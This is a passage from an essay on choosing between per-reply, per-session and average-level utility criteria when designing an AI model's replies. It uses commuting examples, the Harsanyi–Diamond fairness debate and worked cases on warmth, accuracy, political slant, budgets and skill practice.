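Neither example settles the question. If the commuter only wants to minimise average travel time, utility is linear in time, so SER and ESR recommend the same route. The commuter on the uneven route may have nonlinear utility, but the two scores will then usually differ regardless of which one describes that commuter correctly.

A third version comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), in which travelling by car is good on average but much slower on rare days because of an accident. Suppose the car takes 20 minutes on 49 days out of 50 and 120 minutes on the other, while the train always takes 30. The car averages 22 minutes. What the commuter should do depends on how lateness causes harm:

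- If only the total time matters, the car saves 8 minutes a day, and both criteria favor it.
- If the employer fines each late arrival, each trip counts separately. The car is still better unless the fine is as bad as losing more than 400 minutes, because it applies on only one day in 50.
- If the employer fines the commuter only when the average for a month of 20 working days exceeds 28 minutes, quick days can make up for a slow one. One slow day raises the month's average to 25 minutes, which is acceptable, but two raise it to 30.

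The monthly rule also shows why the number of uses matters. The long-run average of 22 minutes is within the limit, but about 6% of months contain two or more slow days and so incur a fine. SER applied to the long-run average would miss those fines. Hayes and colleagues were therefore right to make the answer depend on the employer, but even a flexible employer may use a period too short for SER.

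### The case for the session criterion

The main premise is that users complete tasks over several replies. If one reply contains a program and the next explains it, a user who needed both has what they wanted, even though each reply is incomplete on its own. But if replies were judged together over a year, an assistant could score well by giving a user programs in March and explaining them in June. The session is the natural unit between these extremes.

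One objection is that sessions do not match tasks. A user may sort out a tax form, a birthday present and a broken printer in one session, then return to the tax form the next day. The designer can group replies by task instead, although an assistant may not always recognise when a task continues.

A more serious objection is that the average over a session may not describe the finished task. Four correct changes to a program do not make up for a fifth that stops it from running. In such a case, the designer should score the program at the end of the session instead of averaging the quality of the changes. The case for judging a session as a whole is therefore stronger than the case for averaging within it.

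### The objection from rational choice

The average-level criterion breaks the independence axiom of rational choice, as in the earlier lottery between an all-terse and an all-exhaustive history. In the general form that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard, a person who prefers lottery L to lottery M must still prefer L after someone mixes both with a third one, N, in the same proportion:

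αL + (1 − α)N is better than αM + (1 − α)N.

The earlier user with utility 10 − (a − 5)² prefers getting a reply at level 6 for sure, worth 9, to getting one at level 8 for sure, worth 1. Suppose each option becomes a coin toss between that reply and one at level 2. The average levels are then 4 and 5, which the average-level criterion values at 9 and 10. The user now prefers the lottery that contains level 8, which violates the axiom.

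Before the toss, the user wants level 8 if the coin does not select level 2. Once the coin has landed that way, the user wants level 6. This reversal is hard to defend for a single reply. No reply at level 2 was ever produced, so a reply at level 8 would have nothing to balance.

The underlying problem is that the utility of an average is not linear in probabilities. If p is the probability of level 2 and the alternative is level 8, the average-level score is

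u(2p + 8(1 − p)) = 10 − (3 − 6p)².

The value is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and 10 when p is ½. An expected utility would be linear in p, so it would equal 1 for every p.

Subramani and colleagues generalize the objection. When only finitely many histories are possible, any ranking of lotteries that no utility function over histories can produce must violate the independence axiom or the continuity axiom. They suggest that someone who accepts both axioms may wonder whether goals that no such function can represent offer much.

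The best rebuttal is that, over a long history, the average is itself an outcome. The user receives both kinds of reply and lives with their combined effect. As noted earlier, applying utility to the average of the actual history breaks no axiom. By the earlier formula for random mixing, 10 − 9/n, the expected utility after 3,650 replies is only about 0.002 below the average-level score, so the average-level criterion is a good approximation to a rational preference.

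This counterargument fails when the user asks few questions. If a user asks four tax questions a year, the expected utility is 7.75, which is lower than the 9 from an assistant that always writes at level 6.

It can also fail when the user may leave early. Suppose the user has a 10% chance of leaving after each reply, and so receives ten replies on average. If every user received exactly ten, random mixing would score 9.1 and beat a constant level 6. With the uncertain exit it scores only about 7.7, because many users leave before their replies have balanced out. A designer who knew only the average length of use would therefore choose random mixing, even though the constant level is better.

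Utility functions with a jump cause another problem, even in a very long history. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a goal that is met once the probability of some event reaches 50%, with no benefit from going higher. Suppose a user wants jokes in at least half of all replies, and the assistant includes one with a probability of exactly 50%. The average-level criterion counts the goal as met, but after any odd number of replies, the actual share has reached one half in only 50% of histories. If the assistant raises the probability to 52%, the share reaches one half in about 99% of histories with 3,650 replies.

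### Fair chances and fair results

A dispute in ethics has the same structure. The economist John Harsanyi applied the axioms of expected utility to society and concluded that it should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected with an example like this. A society can give an indivisible good to person A or person B and considers the two results equally good. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin to decide is no better than giving the good to A. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives B a fair chance.

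Let the possible results be (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the numbers are the utilities of A and B, and let society's welfare be the product of the two. The product of the expected utilities (½, ½) is ¼, so the coin toss looks better than giving the good to A. The product is 0 if it is calculated for each result instead, so the toss gains nothing. The first calculation is SER and the second is ESR, with people in place of attributes. Mongin and Pivato (2018) use the usual terms for the two points of view, *ex ante* (before the uncertainty is resolved) and *ex post* (after it is resolved).

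A defender of Harsanyi can point out that after the toss one person still has the good and the other has nothing. Also, if a toss is better than giving the good to A, society should want to toss again whenever A wins. Diamond's side can answer that fairness depends on the procedure. Both people have had their chance, and a second toss would be unfair to the winner.

That appeal to fairness does not help an assistant that serves one person. Qualities of a reply, such as detail and warmth, cannot be treated unfairly, and an even chance of a useful reply is little comfort to a user who got a useless one. Ma and Safra (2016) argue in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* that principles for society's decisions should come from societal norms, not from individual behaviour. If they are right, an exception to independence that is reasonable for a society may not be reasonable within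 one person's life.

Repetition also changes the ethical example. If the good becomes available every week and A and B take turns, they end up with equal shares as well as equal chances. An average-level user likewise needs the balance to actually occur over the history of replies. Diamond's argument is more relevant when a company has to choose between users, such as when it can offer a better model to only half of them. A lottery would then give everyone a fair chance, even though half would still get the worse model.

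### Hard cases

How far replies compensate for each other depends on the attribute. The following judgements come from applying the premises, not from experiments with users.

Factual accuracy mostly fits the per-reply criterion. A correct answer about one tax rule does not make up for a false answer about another, and the harm depends on what the user does with each answer. But if an assistant estimates twelve household bills and the user adds them up, the overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Trust also depends on the overall error rate. A user can rely on an assistant that is right 99% of the time, but may have to check every answer from one that is right 70% of the time, which removes much of the benefit of even its correct answers.

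A reply's length affects both how much of what the prompt requires it covers and how long it takes to read, and a designer should measure these effects separately. Each reply's coverage should be judged on its own. Reading time adds up across replies, so a user with 20 minutes a day for ten replies can spend five minutes on one as long as others take less. The average-level criterion therefore suits reading time, preferably averaged over each day, but not coverage.

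Which criterion suits warmth is less clear. In routine work, a friendly exchange may well make a later curt reply easier to accept, so the average tone over a session or a week could matter more than the tone of any one reply. But a cold reply to someone who has just described a bereavement can hurt at once, and a warm reply about routine work the next day will not undo that. A reasonable combination is to require a minimum level of warmth in each reply to a sensitive prompt and to average warmth over the other replies.

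Two replies with opposite political slants can balance each other only if they concern the same issue and the user reads both before forming a view. If one reply leans left on taxes and the next leans right on immigration, the average slant may be neutral, but the user has received a one-sided account of both subjects.

Here too, the per-reply criterion can fail to distinguish a steady slant from an alternating one. If the penalty is the square of the slant, an assistant that always leans 1 point to the right loses 1 point per reply, and so does one that alternates between 1 point right and 1 point left. Only the average shows that the first assistant pushes the user steadily in one direction. A designer should therefore limit the slant of each reply and also check the average for each issue. Hayes and colleagues describe a similar refinement in traffic control, where a city's average pollution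 can hide high levels around a school. They suggest separate pollution objectives for the whole city and for sensitive areas.

A writer who asks for feedback needs both criticism and encouragement. Criticism should be judged reply by reply, because a reply about an essay with a serious flaw has to mention that flaw, whatever the assistant says about other essays. Encouragement can be averaged, since motivation builds up over many replies and a harsh one can be acceptable after several encouraging ones. However, the average can mislead if the writer quits early. Five harsh replies followed by five kind ones have the same average as alternating harsh and kind replies, but the writer may give up after the third harsh one.

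Spending by an agent that makes purchases is one of the clearest cases for applying utility to totals. Money left over from one purchase can pay for another, and a budget makes the value of a dollar depend on earlier spending. But a budget limits what the agent actually spends, so meeting it on average isn't enough. If the user's limit is $300 a month and the agent spends either nothing or $600 each month with equal chances, its expected spending is $300, yet it exceeds the limit in half of all months. The budget should therefore apply to each month's total. Whether a purchase was what the user wanted still has to be judged reply by reply, especially if the user can't return it.

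Doing a task for the user is often faster than teaching it, but the user loses practice. Suppose someone has ten spreadsheet tasks a month and needs to do four of them to keep the skill. The assistant can complete the six urgent ones and coach the user through the other four. This may well be better than doing part of every task, because the user practises four tasks in full and saves time on six. All the premises for averaging hold if the tasks use the same skill and the user will not need to use it without help before the practice has had an effect. The skill has to be the same because teaching spreadsheet formulas does not make up for lost practice in writing.

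### A default when the criterion is unknown

If the assistant can write every reply at the user's favourite level without loss of quality, the designer does not need to know which criterion the user applies, because a steady level 5 scores 10 under all of them. The choice of a default criterion matters only when moderate replies are worse than the midpoint between specialised ones.

If utility is concave, there is a good argument for using the per-reply criterion by default. By Jensen's inequality, the per-reply score is never higher than the session score (if sessions have equal length), and the session score is never higher than the average-level score. The per-reply score is therefore a policy's lowest score under the three criteria, so maximising it gives the user the highest guaranteed score, whichever criterion applies.

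In the three-action problem of Kim and colleagues, the even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives an average-level user 0.45 points more than always choosing (4, 4), but gives a per-reply user 0.58 points less. If points on the two criteria are comparable, the designer should choose the mix only if the user is more than about 56% likely to follow the average-level criterion.

However, the guarantee can come with a large loss. If the moderate reply were only (3.1, 3.1), it would score 2.26. Choosing it would give a per-reply user 0.07 points more than the mix, and an average-level user 0.96 points fewer. The designer should then mix unless the chance that the user follows the per-reply criterion is at least 94%. The argument reverses with convex utility, because the average-level score is then the lower of the two. Utility is convex for, say, a user who collects ideas and values one brilliant reply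 more than two decent ones.

Setting minimum levels is another option, and it depends less on knowing which criterion applies. Tu and colleagues show that calculating utility and aggregating over replies can be done in either order if the designer uses the worst case instead of the average and defines utility as the lowest of the suitably scaled attributes. For example, if the worst level of detail in any reply is 3 and the worst level of warmth is 4, the lowest number is 3. Finding the lowest attribute in each reply first, and then the worst reply, also gives 3. This approach is too cautious as a complete objective, but it suits attributes for which any very low level would be unacceptable. Similarly, Hayes and colleagues reject any random policy for operating a dam if the policy might empty the reservoir and devastate a nearby town, however good its other outcomes are.

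The per-reply criterion is therefore a defensible default for a personal assistant, with reading time, spending and practice totalled over a suitable period. The designer should depart from it when moderate replies are much worse than specialised ones, or when a user's choices between whole histories of replies show that variation does little harm. Hayes and colleagues recommend keeping several policies when users are unsure of their preferences or may change them, so that users can review the chosen policy and switch. An assistant could therefore offer a steady style and a varied one, and let the user choose after a few weeks with each.
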